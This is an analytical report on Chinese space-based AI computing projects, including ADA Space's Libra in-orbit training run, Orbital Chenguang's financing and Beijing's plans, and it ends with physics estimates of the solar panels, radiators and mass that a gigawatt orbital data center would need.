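The first results came six weeks later in a company release, ACN Newswire's *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (2026). Libra, the most powerful of the eight satellites, is rated at 32 petaflops in FP8, an eight-bit number format. Petaflops are the floating-point counterpart of POPS. ADA Space says its Star Compute satellites total nearly 50 POPS. If that total counts Libra's petaflops as POPS, Libra supplies about two thirds of the constellation's computing power.

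Libra ran and trained Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with about 32 billion parameters. One training run lasted 45 minutes and 33 seconds without a break. In each training step, the computer makes a prediction, measures the error, calculates how each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts the parameters. Libra did all of this in orbit and adjusted every parameter, whereas many engineers save memory by training only a small addition to a model. The error fell steadily, which is good evidence that the chips were calculating correctly despite the radiation. ADA Space calls the run a record for a single orbit and compares it with about 15 minutes for Google's test chip in space.

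The run was too short to produce a new model of that size. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for every token, or fragment of a word. At its full rated speed, Libra could have trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 450 million tokens in 45 minutes. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens to train Qwen3. Libra would need seven years of continuous work at full speed to process that many, and ADA Space designs its satellites to last three to five. Adapting an existing model to a new task takes much less data, and a satellite like Libra could plausibly do that. Training a large model from scratch would require many satellites working together, which is much harder, and ADA Space has not yet reported trying it.

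The evidence on cooling is also incomplete. According to the release, the pumps and radiators are working normally and can support a 10-kilowatt computer continuously. But the record run covered only about half of one orbit. In a dawn-dusk orbit the satellite should have had sunlight throughout, and ADA Space has not explained why the run ended when it did. The engineers may have planned to stop then, but heat or a draining battery could also have ended the run, as on BUPT-1. A run of several days would show whether the computer can operate continuously. The release contains no results from the laser network.

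CAICT's involvement makes the tests more credible than the company's word alone, but CAICT is not a neutral observer. It organized the forum at which Wang Yabo presented Star Compute, and its chief engineer publicly argues that computing will move into space. Still, CAICT concluded that the technical approach is "initially feasible" and provides data for further development, which is a milder claim than ADA Space's headline.

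Libra also shows how ambitious Star Compute's final targets are. ADA Space wants 100,000 petaflops from its 2,400 inference satellites, or about 42 each, which is close to what Libra has now. The 400 training satellites are to supply a million petaflops, or 2,500 each. That is almost 80 times Libra's speed and 25 times that of the most powerful future computer design in the HKEX document. If Libra's computer draws about 10 kilowatts, a training satellite with the same chips would need close to 800 kilowatts. More efficient chips would reduce that figure, but the training satellites would still have to be much larger than Libra.

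### Twenty satellites in seventeen months

The two launches put 20 satellites into orbit within 17 months, or slightly more than one a month. To have 1,000 before 2030, ADA Space would have to launch about 25 a month from the October launch onward, more than twenty times its rate so far. The actual requirement is higher because the first twelve satellites will reach the end of their design life between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Zhao puts satellite lifespans at 5 to 10 years, but the company's figure of three to five is more likely to be right for its own designs. With a lifespan of three to five years, keeping 1,000 satellites in orbit would take 200 to 330 new ones every year.

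Both organizations are behind schedule. Zhejiang Lab said in May 2025 that it would have more than 50 computing satellites in place by the end of that year, but it had only twelve. ADA Space said in January 2026 that its second and third groups would both launch in 2026. The October satellites were only part of the second group. The company asked for a rocket to launch the third in the last quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 3,000 kilograms, enough for 14 satellites. Its release of 26 November still mentions only the first two groups.

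Rockets are one reason for the delays. In January 2026 ADA Space lost two experimental satellites when a new type of rocket failed on its first flight. The loss was small, about 8.4 million yuan (1.2 million dollars), but the company had no insurance, since insurers usually refuse to cover first flights. Factory capacity is another limit. ADA Space says it needs about four months to develop and build a satellite, and its plant in Chongzhou can print around 200 sets of structural parts a year. Even if every set went to Star Compute, the company would be several hundred sets short of what it needs before 2030.

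It is reasonable to expect a constellation of 50 or 60 satellites by late 2027, when the approval requires ADA Space to finish building them, but not a thousand by 2030. As of May 2026 the company had orders for 37 satellites, which may include some of the October eight. Together with the first twelve, that makes at most 49, close to the 60 it has permission for. Much faster growth is possible in principle. SpaceX launched its first batch of 60 Starlink communications satellites in May 2019 and had put more than 1,000 into orbit by January 2021. But SpaceX had its own reusable rockets and paid for the satellites itself, while ADA Space has to buy its launches.

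Computing power has grown much faster than the number of satellites. The October launch added only eight satellites but raised total computing power almost tenfold. About 30 more satellites like Libra would bring the total to 1,000 POPS, Zhejiang Lab's original goal for a network of thousands of satellites, although the comparison is rough because the two projects may count different kinds of calculation. The number of satellites is therefore a poor measure of progress toward orbital data centers. It matters much more for observing the Earth, because one powerful satellite cannot be in several places at once.

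### What ADA Space earns and what it can afford

ADA Space first applied to list in Hong Kong in January 2025 and reapplied that August, according to Zhitongcaijing's *China Star Aerospace once again submitted to the Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2025). It cleared the exchange's hearing in October 2026, and trading began on 13 November. The company sold its shares at HK$24.90, the bottom of its price range, and raised HK$750 million (about 660 million yuan), according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI satellite maker Adaspace slips in Hong Kong debut* (2026). International investors ordered 1.79 times the number of shares offered to them. The price dipped at the start and stood at HK$25.26 by midday, according to Bamboo Works' *Adaspace edges up in Hong Kong trading debut*.

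In April 2026, private investors put in 3.55 billion yuan, more than five times what the listing raised, at a valuation of about 11.6 billion yuan.

The accounts in the HKEX document show a growing business that loses more money every year.

| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 507.5 | 553.5 | 702.7 |
| of which AI computing satellites | 0 | 77.7 | 224.8 |
| Loss for the year | 139.3 | 177.2 | 255.9 |
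| Cash at year end | 124.6 | 588.3 | 710.9 |

Part of ADA Space's 2025 loss came from writing off 95 million yuan that customers owed it, mainly because more bills had gone unpaid for over two years. The company also depends on a few customers, with the five largest providing 78 percent of revenue. Bamboo Works' *Riding on the space fever, Adaspace eyes Hong Kong listing* had criticized the reliance on a single customer shown in an earlier filing. That customer provided 31 percent of revenue in 2024, and the largest customer in 2025 provided 26 percent.

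In 2025, 63 percent of revenue came from what ADA Space calls satellite-based solutions, which include three-dimensional models of cities, software for local governments, and tourism and gaming applications. The category also includes "space intelligence and computing services", but the company's example is a system that generates 3D scenes for games and other creative projects, rather than an orbital data center. The accounts don't list sales of computing time from orbit separately, so any such sales were too small for ADA Space to report on their own.

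ADA Space does earn money by building computing satellites for others. It had data-sharing agreements with customers for ten of the first twelve satellites, which indicates that those customers own them. Zhejiang Lab is presumably one of the buyers. In 2025, the company's gross margin on computing satellites, before research and administrative costs, was only 7.6 percent, partly because one contract paid less than ADA Space had spent on it.

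The company has also moved away from selling its satellites' images. In February 2026 it gave up its surveying and mapping license, and it now buys images from other companies when it needs them. It expects this to cost less than 5 million yuan a year, so the direct effect is minor. But a qualified outside company must now receive and decode the images from the satellites that ADA Space operates, which makes in-orbit processing a less natural business for ADA Space than for Zhejiang Lab.

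The 37 satellites on order have a combined contract value of 1.23 billion yuan, or about 33 million each. A thousand at that price would cost 33 billion yuan, 47 times ADA Space's revenue in 2025. The company's cash at the end of 2025 plus everything it raised in 2026 totals about 4.9 billion yuan before any spending in 2026, enough for roughly 150 satellites. Mass production could lower the price, and more powerful satellites like Libra could raise it. The company is in no danger of running out of money soon, but it can reach 1,000 satellites only if customers buy most of them or investors provide several times as much as they have so far.

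## The other Chinese projects and who finances them

Orbital Chenguang, a Beijing company with one satellite in orbit, announced in April 2026 that banks might lend it up to 57.7 billion yuan ($8.4 billion), about 80 times ADA Space's revenue in 2025. It also wants to build much larger data centers, of about a gigawatt each.

### Beijing's plan for 2035

The Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology set up Orbital Chenguang at the end of 2024 and controls it. Zhang Shancong heads both. In November 2025 the institute and Beijing's science and technology commission presented a plan for a space data center in a dawn-dusk orbit at 700 to 800 km. According to Xinhua's *Beijing to build space data center 700-800 km above Earth* (2025), the system would have satellites that compute, satellites that relay data, and control stations on the ground.

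*太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮*, a report in the Shanghai Securities News, gives the most detailed account of the timetable. By the end of 2027, the institute wants to have working methods for powering and cooling computers in orbit, and a first constellation with 200 kilowatts of power and 1,000 POPS that would only process data from space. Between 2028 and 2030, it wants to learn to assemble large structures in orbit, cut costs and build a second constellation that also computes for users on the ground. Between 2031 and 2035, mass-produced satellites would dock with one another to form the large centers.

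Tang (2025), in *Beijing Institute to Build China's First Space Computing Center*, first says that the institute will build the center within five years, similar to CASC's target of 2030, but later gives 2035 as the date for the large center. The institute wants 400,000 petaflops of computing power by 2030, which Tang compares to the total of all data centers on the ground in China in late 2025. At the efficiency of the institute's first test satellite, Chenguang-1, that would take almost 100 megawatts, or 16,000 such satellites. The real figure would probably be higher, because Chenguang-1's rating counts only simple INT4 operations.

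Meanwhile, data centers on the ground keep growing. Beijing alone had 82,000 petaflops of computing power by mid-2026, having added 22,000 in six months, according to Beijing Daily's *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026). At that rate, the city takes a little over a week to add as much computing power as the first constellation would have.

### Megawatts, one gigawatt or sixteen

Reports on the Beijing plan give its final power as megawatts, one gigawatt or 16 gigawatts. In the version that 上海证券报 summarizes, the whole system would have a power of over a gigawatt, with several centers of about one gigawatt each and room for around a million AI chips per center. *Beijing institute plans to build space data centers* (Yang and Wang, 2025) gives 16 centers with a combined power of 16 gigawatts. The two larger figures are compatible, since "over a gigawatt" is only a minimum.

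The megawatt figure is almost certainly a mistake. It appears in Xinhua's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space*, which also describes the same project as exceeding one gigawatt. According to that article, the "megawatt-scale" center would have more computing power than all of China's current data centers on the ground, but a megawatt would run only about 170 satellites like Chenguang-1. The mistake may have come from translation, because one Chinese word for gigawatt, 千兆瓦 ("thousand megawatts"), means "megawatt" without its first character.

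### Chenguang-1 has flown

The institute had planned to launch Chenguang-1 in late 2025 or early 2026. *China Launches Three Test Satellites for Space-Based AI Computing* (Hu and Song, 2026) reports that the satellite reached orbit on 24 July 2026 aboard a Lijian-1 rocket. The same rocket carried two other test satellites for space computing, one with Chinese-made graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

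Chenguang-1 weighs about 400 kg and carries a server with eight AI chips. Cheng Bin of Tsinghua University told Beijing Daily that this is far fewer than the thousands of chips in a data center on the ground, but enough to run common models and hold a fluent conversation.

The satellite's main purpose is to test power and cooling. Its solar array concentrates sunlight, so it needs a smaller area of expensive cells but must point accurately at the Sun. The satellite distributes power at 270 volts, which Zhang said is the highest voltage on any spacecraft in orbit. The main circuits of the International Space Station run at about 160 volts. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so the cables can be thinner and lighter, which would matter a great deal in a gigawatt-sized structure. For cooling, the satellite has a flexible graphene radiator that can shed 500 watts per square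 meter, so about 12 square meters would be enough for the satellite's full 6 kilowatts.

On 27 November 2026 the institute announced that Chenguang-1 had passed its tests and was now open to outside users, who can run or train models on it or use its power, cooling and control systems to test their own equipment. The satellite had already run four specialized and two general-purpose models for users including China Mobile's research institute. The announcement did not include how long the server can run at full load.

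The first constellation is probably behind schedule. Its planned 200 kilowatts would require 33 satellites as powerful as Chenguang-1. But for 2027, Zhang spoke of developing a second-generation test satellite, working on assembly in orbit and moving toward "small-scale" demonstration. The institute could still launch the constellation by the end of that year if it started production soon, but Zhang gave no sign that it will.

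### The 57.7 billion yuan

A credit line is the most a bank is prepared to lend a company, and the bank pays nothing when it agrees to one. The company applies for a loan later, and the bank can check the company's finances and the state of the project before paying. The company must repay whatever it borrows, with interest. Equity is money that investors pay for shares in the company, which they lose if the project fails. Neither counts as spending on a data center until the company pays for something, such as a satellite or a launch.

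Part of Orbital Chenguang's 57.7 billion yuan is even less firm than a credit line. According to 上海证券报, the total combines strategic credit agreements with letters of intent, in which a bank says only that it is willing to offer credit. The newspaper does not give the amount for each. China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed* names all 12 banks, including the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China.

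That article's headline presents the whole sum as financing already in place, and Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) calls it "financing commitments". TechRepublic's *China Startup Secures $8.4B in Credit Lines for Orbital Data Center Push* (2026) more accurately notes that the company cannot use the money immediately.

In a similar deal in September 2026, two Chinese companies announced a constellation of more than 1,000 computing satellites, called "String of Space" (太空之弦), with 10 billion yuan in strategic credit from two large state banks. Only 1 billion yuan of that is in the first tranche, according to *两大银行百亿元“陪跑”，助力企业将超千颗计算卫星送上天* (胡, 2026). If Orbital Chenguang's banks released the same share at first, the company could borrow a little under 6 billion yuan, but there is no evidence that they have agreed to release even that much.

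Orbital Chenguang would also probably struggle to repay the full 57.7 billion yuan soon. At 3 percent, the interest alone would be about 1.7 billion yuan a year, more than twice ADA Space's revenue in 2025. Orbital Chenguang is still testing its technology and has one small satellite to offer customers. The banks' interest in lending shows that they take Beijing's policy seriously, but they risk very little until they lend.

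The equity is better evidence of support because investors have bought shares. Orbital Chenguang completed three rounds between April and June 2026. Eight investors took part in the first, four funds linked to the city of Beijing or its technology district in the second, and Baidu's venture capital arm and others in the third. The published accounts don't include the amounts. The only firm figure for earlier support comes from China in Space, which reports that the institute received at least 140 million yuan from backers including the city government and the computer maker Lenovo.

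The city of Beijing has also made the project a priority in its science and technology planning for 2026 to 2030, 张 reports. This gives the institute a better claim to city funding than a company would normally have, but it doesn't put the project into the national Five-Year Plan.

### Zhongke Tiansuan

Zhongke Tiansuan, also called Comospace, wants to put 10,000 Chinese-made GPUs into orbit by 2030. The Beijing company raised "hundreds of millions of yuan" for this in an early funding round, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Data-Centers-in-Space Firm Raises Fresh Funds* (2026). Investors included the Shanghai Future Industry Fund and Shenzhen Capital Group, both backed by city governments.

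An AI-generated summary on the Caixin Global page adds a solar array of one square kilometer, more than 100 megawatts of power and 10^19 operations per second, or 10,000 POPS. The computing figure fits 10,000 GPUs, since one POPS is realistic for a powerful chip. The power figure doesn't fit, because it would allow 10 kilowatts for each GPU, whereas the Beijing institute allows about one. An array of that size could also produce several times 100 megawatts with good solar cells. The GPUs and the array may belong to different stages of the project, but it would be unwise to treat "over 100 megawatts by 2030" as a firm target.

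The company's Aurora 1000 computer had run for more than 1,000 days aboard a Jilin-1 imaging satellite by December 2025, Xinhua reports. That means it reached space more than a year before the company was founded in June 2024, so the engineers presumably built it in earlier jobs. The next model, Aurora 5000, has a Chinese GPU and was due for trials in orbit in 2026. The company and two others also plan to test high-powered computing on a pair of satellites by March 2027, according to China in Space.

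The company's chief executive, Liu Yaoqi, expects to start with satellite images, then serve communications networks, and only later provide computing for users on the ground, such as driverless cars and drones. His example of an early product is an app that would use satellite data to guide fishing boats to the largest schools of fish, and such an app needs far fewer than 10,000 GPUs.

### The Tiansuan constellation and its cloud

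Several organizations use the name Tiansuan (天算), which means roughly "computing in the sky". The Tiansuan constellation is a research project that the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) started in 2021. The small satellite BUPT-1 is part of the same research effort. The project is separate from Zhongke Tiansuan.

Sources disagree about its size. In July 2026, *China targets new space-based computing network* (Ling, 2026) reported eight of a planned 300 satellites. Five weeks later, Xinhua reported 16 satellites and seven ground stations. Launches in between could explain the gap, but a difference in counting is more likely. For example, BUPT may include partners' satellites that carry its equipment or software. Sixteen is the newer figure and comes from an account based on the developer's own statements, but eight may be closer to the number BUPT built for itself.

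In August 2026 the university announced regular service from a computing cloud that runs on these satellites. A user submits a program, and the system sends it to a suitable satellite, runs it, monitors it and returns the result. Without such a service, a research group would have to negotiate with a satellite operator for each experiment or launch a satellite itself. More than 60 institutions have used the constellation for tests in orbit, and the cloud has had more than 100 users. The university calls the service experimental, and Xinhua's report mentions no prices, so these user counts are better evidence of demand from researchers than of a commercial market.

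The constellation probably also accounts for much of Beijing's larger total. The city counts 39 satellites with AI computing in orbit that Beijing organizations operate or helped to build, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行* (2026). "Helped to build" is a broad category, and the figure includes satellites whose main purpose isn't computing.

### Shanghai's two constellations

Fudan University and the company Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan Space Technology are planning about 1,000 satellites under the name Xingshu, or "Star Hub". They want to serve weather agencies, emergency services and natural resource authorities, and to rent out computing by the hour to companies in fields such as shipping and finance.

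The design combines computing satellites, which have a lot of processing power, with "edge" satellites, which process the data they collect. In the first group, one computing satellite would work with a weather satellite and an imaging satellite over laser links. The developers had presented this group by the end of July 2026, but 胡's *京沪抢抓太空算力未来产业* (2026) mentions no launch. The next stage is two computing satellites with 12 edge satellites, followed by 50 with 100, and eventually the full network. Between those two stages, the share of computing satellites would rise from one in seven to one in three, which could leave more capacity to rent out. The developers expect the project to help raise the annual output of Shanghai's space computing industry above 100 billion yuan, but that forecast covers many companies, so we can't infer the project's own budget from it.

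Shanghai's "gigawatt" ambition comes from the Pearl constellation (明珠), which the company Dongfang Tiansuan presented in September 2026. The project has 27 partners, including the cloud provider Alibaba Cloud, the chip designer Biren and three large makers of solar panels, according to 胡's *上海要把吉瓦级算力搬上太空* (2026). The company wants to start with test satellites and then launch in larger numbers as rockets allow. It has not given a date for reaching a gigawatt. Dong Chaofeng of Biren said at the launch event that most computing in orbit still runs on one chip in one machine, and that working clusters would take another two to three years.

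### S·AIDC-1

S·AIDC-1 is a much simpler project. The Chinese computing provider S·AIDC developed the satellite, and CAS Space, a rocket company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, launched it on 20 September 2026, according to Yicai's *China's CAS Space Sends AI Computing Power Satellite Into Space*. The satellite carries a camera and an AI computer meant to recognize objects in the camera's pictures, for uses such as farming and disaster relief.

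S·AIDC-1 is probably the same satellite as 超智算一号, which its backers presented in Beijing on 29 May. The Chinese name means roughly "Super AI Computing No. 1", which is close to "S·AIDC-1". *多地前瞻布局太空算力领域* (贺, 2026) reports that the backers also founded an alliance at the event to develop the technology and find uses for it.

### The Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center

BUPT and a group of companies also lead the Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center, which opened on 29 June 2026. Beijing's bureau of economy and information technology approved it, according to 证券日报's *北京加码布局太空算力产业* (2026). The center has its own operating company and an associated alliance, which started with 108 prospective members.

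Its six research areas cover most of what a computing satellite needs. The first three are chips designed for space, computing hardware with very fast connections, and satellite platforms together with facilities for testing them on the ground. The other three are running large AI models on satellite hardware, a cloud platform that links satellites to computers on the ground, and trials of satellite applications.

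Xinhua's *Beijing Approves Space Computing Industry Innovation Center* (2026) gives an earlier version of the list, which differs in two ways. The area on AI models covered models "under constrained power conditions", so the planners were thinking of satellites with little electricity to spare, far less than a gigawatt. The last area covered selling computing as a service, with "tokenized operations", which probably means charging by the number of tokens a model processes. By the time the center opened, the Beijing government described that area in terms of satellite applications. The center may only have reworded its list, but the newer version is closer to in-orbit processing.

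At the opening, the center also released a standard framework for satellite operating systems, which could let the same software run on satellites from different builders.

### What each project has planned, launched and raised

| Project | Target | Date | Planned power | In orbit | Known money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital Chenguang | 16 centers | 2035 | About 1 GW each | 1 test satellite | At least 140 million yuan to the institute; three equity rounds of unknown size; up to 57.7 billion yuan in possible credit |
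| Zhongke Tiansuan | 10,000 GPUs | 2030 | Over 100 MW, doubtful | 1 computer on another operator's satellite | Hundreds of millions of yuan |
| Tiansuan constellation | 300 satellites | Not given | Not given | 8 or 16 satellites | Not given |
| Xingshu | About 1,000 satellites | Not given | Not given | No launch reported | Not given |
| Pearl | Gigawatt-class constellation | Not given | About 1 GW | No launch reported | Not given |
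| String of Space | Over 1,000 satellites | Not given | Not given | No launch reported | 10 billion yuan in credit lines, 1 billion in the first tranche |
| S·AIDC-1 | 1 satellite | Launched 2026 | Not given | 1 satellite | Not given |

S·AIDC-1 does only in-orbit processing. The Tiansuan constellation and Xingshu mostly do the same, although both also let outsiders use their computers. String of Space starts with in-orbit processing, since its developers want to spend the next two to three years adding computers to ordinary imaging satellites.

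Orbital Chenguang, Zhongke Tiansuan and Pearl want to build orbital data centers eventually. Chenguang-1 already offers general computing to outside users, so it is a tiny version of one. But even Orbital Chenguang intends to process data from space first.

Most of the known support comes from cities, universities and state banks. Governments also pay for most current uses, such as disaster prevention and ocean monitoring, according to Ding Botao of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, cited in *太空算力“星”途* (刘, 2026).

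### Ties to CASC

No published account shows that any of these projects is part of CASC's gigawatt plan. Chenguang-1 and S·AIDC-1 used rockets from CAS Space, which is a different company from CASC despite the similar name.

The Shanghai Institute of Space Power-Sources, which belongs to CASC, is a partner in the Pearl constellation. Another CASC institute, the Shanghai Aerospace Electronic Technology Institute, is in the technical half of the alliance behind 超智算一号. But CASC's institutes supply parts to much of the Chinese space industry, so their involvement is weak evidence that CASC's management has adopted either project.

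The Beijing plan is the closest match to CASC's. Both call for gigawatt-scale computing in orbit for users on the ground, and the Beijing plan became public two months before CASC's January statement. CASC, as the industry's "chain leader", could plausibly adopt the plan. Even then, Orbital Chenguang would not start building its gigawatt centers until 2031, after the period that CASC's promise covers.

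## How large a gigawatt in orbit would be

A gigawatt is about 100,000 times the power of the computer on Libra, the most powerful satellite ADA Space has launched. Neither CASC nor Orbital Chenguang has published a design for a system of that size, but physics determines most of its dimensions. The system would need solar panels to supply the power, radiators to release that power as heat, and a structure to hold them.

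CASC's gigawatt could mean either the output of the panels or the power that reaches the chips. A gigawatt at the panels is easier to achieve, because some power is lost on the way to the chips.

### Solar panels

Near the Earth, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces the Sun directly. Good solar cells for spacecraft turn about 30 percent of that into electricity, or about 408 watts per square meter. A gigawatt therefore takes about 2.45 square kilometers of panels, the area of some 340 football pitches.

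Delivering a gigawatt to the chips takes more than twice as much. Turyshev calculates the losses for one megawatt, and because panel area grows in proportion to power, multiplying his figures by a thousand gives those for a gigawatt.

| Assumption added at each step | Panel area for one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Cells of 30 percent efficiency, no losses | 2.5 km² |
| 300 watts per square meter, because of gaps between cells, heat and imperfect pointing | 3.3 km² |
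| 25 percent more power for pumps, steering, radios and conversion | 4.2 km² |
| 8 percent loss between the panels and the main circuit | 4.5 km² |
| Full sunlight only 95 percent of the time | 4.8 km² |
| Panels 15 percent weaker at the end of their life | 5.6 km² |

These figures assume an orbit with almost constant sunlight. In a low orbit with sunlight 60 percent of the time, the same formula gives about 9.3 square kilometers. With cells that store 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the batteries for the dark part of each orbit would weigh around 6,000 tonnes. They would go through tens of thousands of charging cycles in a few years, so an operator would probably drain them less deeply each time, which would require more batteries.

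### Radiators

Nearly all of the gigawatt ends up as heat. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the radiated power in watts, A is the area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius above absolute zero). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is the power the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature. Good coatings reach about 0.9.

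At 330 kelvin (57 °C), a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 605 watts per square meter. A flat radiator emits heat from both sides, so each square meter of radiator sheds about 1.2 kilowatts. Radiating a gigawatt of heat takes about 0.8 square kilometers of radiators, a third of the area of the solar panels.

That figure leaves out the heat that the radiators absorb from direct sunlight, sunlight reflected by the Earth, and the Earth's infrared light. In his base case, Turyshev subtracts 150 watts per square meter for this heat, and takes off 15 percent because parts of the spacecraft block the radiators' view of space. If both corrections apply to each side of the panel, a square meter of panel sheds only about 730 watts. The satellites also have to shed heat from their pumps and other equipment, which brings the total to 1.25 gigawatts. The radiators would then cover about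 1.7 square kilometers.

Even this works only if the radiators stay edge-on to the Sun. A white surface facing the Sun and absorbing a fifth of the sunlight would take in about 270 watts per square meter, almost half of what it radiates.

Hotter radiators can be much smaller, because the heat they radiate rises with the fourth power of their temperature. A panel at 363 kelvin (90 °C) sheds 46 percent more heat than one at 330 kelvin (57 °C). But the chips limit how hot the coolant can be. Modern AI chips slow themselves down at around 83 to 85 °C, and the coolant has to be 15 to 25 degrees colder than the chip, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026), an analysis for the research organization Forethought. It puts the practical maximum for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C. The 57 °C in this example is near the top of that range, and Turyshev's own figure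 of 350 kelvin (77 °C) is well above it. At 40 °C, the radiators would need about 24 percent more area than at 57 °C, before counting absorbed heat.

Chips also use more electricity when they run hotter. In *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026) extrapolate from Nvidia's published data and estimate that a chip uses about a third more energy per token with coolant at 60 °C than with coolant at 35 °C. An operator who shrinks the radiators by running them hotter may therefore need larger solar panels.

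### Why space does not cool for free

The phone company China Mobile gives the cold of space as one reason for putting computers there. In June 2026 it said servers could release heat directly into surroundings close to −270 °C, which would sharply cut the cost of cooling, the China Securities Journal reported.

The stated temperature of space is correct, but it has very little effect on how much heat a radiator loses. Net heat loss depends on the difference between the fourth power of the radiator's temperature and the fourth power of its surroundings' temperature. For a radiator at 330 kelvin in surroundings at 3 kelvin, the surroundings' contribution is less than a hundred-millionth of the radiator's. Even if space were at 200 kelvin (−73 °C), the radiator's capacity would be only 13 percent lower.

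A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. Many data centers on the ground cool themselves by evaporating water, which removes about 2.4 megawatts of heat at one liter per second. Removing the same heat in orbit would take about 2,000 square meters of two-sided radiators at 57 °C. Li Hongge, a professor at Beihang University in Beijing, told the newspaper that without a dedicated cooling system, an ordinary graphics chip could burn out within minutes in a vacuum, and that such a system makes the satellite bulkier and heavier.

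The possible savings are also smaller than China Mobile suggests. It said nearly half of the electricity in a very large computing cluster goes to cooling. According to Parrack and Moorhouse, the share is 7 to 10 percent at Google and Meta, which have some of the most efficient data centers.

Experts disagree about how serious the cooling problem is. Pan (2026), in the World Economic Forum article *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, suggests that cooling may be the industry's biggest obstacle. Angeris (2026), in *Cooling in space*, concludes that it is "definitely doable". The radiators are smaller than the solar panels, so cooling alone can't rule out a data center whose panels are feasible. This supports Angeris, but only on whether cooling is physically possible.

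Comparing areas understates the engineering difficulty, though. A solar panel sends its power through a wire, but a radiator needs pipes of fluid to carry heat from the chips to its far edges, and a small piece of debris can puncture a pipe. Turyshev treats punctures as random events whose expected number rises with area and time. If a radiator of 100 square meters had a one percent chance of a puncture each year, 1.7 square kilometers of radiators would average about 170 punctures a year. Designers would have to divide the radiators into many sections, with valves to close off leaks, and the valves and extra pipes would add mass.

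Chinese manufacturers already face a small version of this problem. Zhang reports in *Are Orbiting AI Data Centers China's Next Commercial Space Opportunity?* that Xue Xiaobu, chairman of the satellite maker Qingdao Shanghe Feisuo Space Technology, told a roundtable in July 2026 that computing satellites have to shed heat at about 10 times the density of conventional ones. The China Securities Journal puts the total heat of a high-performance computing satellite at 10 to 100 times that of a conventional one. Both comparisons are loose because conventional satellites vary a lot.

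Many satellites can shed their heat through their outer walls, but a tenfold increase can be more than the walls can radiate. A cube one meter on each side, with its walls at 27 °C, could radiate at most about 2.5 kilowatts. Libra's 10-kilowatt computer needs radiators that unfold. Zhang also reports an industry estimate that cooling makes up close to 30 percent of the cost of building a computing satellite, compared with 10 to 15 percent for a conventional one.

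### Mass

Specific power is the number of watts a satellite supplies for each kilogram it weighs. Satellites supplying a gigawatt would weigh a total of 10,000 tonnes at 100 watts per kilogram, or 50,000 tonnes at 20 watts per kilogram. That is roughly 24 to 120 times the weight of the International Space Station, which is about 420 tonnes.

Existing satellites are closer to the heavy end. Chenguang-1 supplies 6 kilowatts and weighs about 400 kilograms, which is 15 watts per kilogram. At that ratio, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 67,000 tonnes. This somewhat overstates the weight needed, since Chenguang-1's builders wanted to test new equipment and had no reason to save every kilogram. SpaceX's mass-produced Starlink V2 mini communications satellites supply more power for their weight. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia study,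 models them at 37 watts per kilogram in sunlight. But it assumes sunlight for only 60 percent of each orbit, so the average over a whole orbit is about 22.

Turyshev estimates that a computing satellite would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt delivered to the chips, or 17 to 29 watts per kilogram. For a gigawatt, the solar panels would weigh 16,900 tonnes and the radiators 12,500. Everything else, including the structure, engines, fuel, shielding and packaging for the chips, would add 5,000 to 30,000 tonnes.

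This makes 100 watts per kilogram look very ambitious. Turyshev also calculates a lower limit on mass that counts only panels and radiators and leaves out most of the losses, and it is still 22.8 kilograms per kilowatt, or 44 watts per kilogram. To get more power per kilogram, engineers would need lighter parts than he assumes. He already assumes panels that produce 100 watts per kilogram on their own. Gaalema and colleagues give lower figures for the panels of existing satellites, including 61.5 watts per kilogram for the newest panels on the space station.

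The mass of the radiators is the most uncertain part. Parrack and Moorhouse calculate that the space station's radiators, a design from the 1990s, shed about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, the radiators for a gigawatt would weigh 77,000 tonnes, more than Turyshev's entire system. Parrack and Moorhouse expect about 175 watts per kilogram from carbon-fiber radiators running at higher temperatures, which would cut the weight to 5,700 tonnes, but nobody has flown such a radiator. Hardware that NASA has tested on the ground implies about 90 watts per kilogram, close to the 100 in Turyshev's base case, so his figure seems the most reasonable for a system built in the next few years.

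### Keeping it running

Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, adds robots, spares and replaceable parts to his earlier design, raising its mass to 50–75 kilograms per kilowatt. A one-gigawatt data center would weigh 50,000–75,000 tonnes and need another 5,300–9,000 tonnes of supplies every year, or 15–25 tonnes a day.

Most of this work is planned replacement. Each megawatt would need about 400 standard operations a year, only about 70 of them for failed or worn-out parts. The rest replace working equipment on a schedule, largely because newer chips do more with the same power. For a gigawatt, that makes about 1,100 operations a day, which Turyshev estimates would require 250 to 350 robots. He scaled these figures up from a small system, so they are only a rough guide. An operator could instead replace whole satellites, but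 he expects this to take 10 to 15 tonnes per megawatt each year, about twice as much as servicing them.

### One structure or thousands of satellites

A gigawatt could be split among 100,000 satellites of 10 kilowatts, 10,000 of 100 kilowatts or 1,000 of one megawatt. SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite is close to the middle size, with a computing payload of 120 kilowatts (James, 2026, *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*). At 100 kilowatts, each satellite in Turyshev's base case would have about 560 square meters of solar panels, a little more than two tennis courts, and would weigh 3.4 to 5.9 tonnes.

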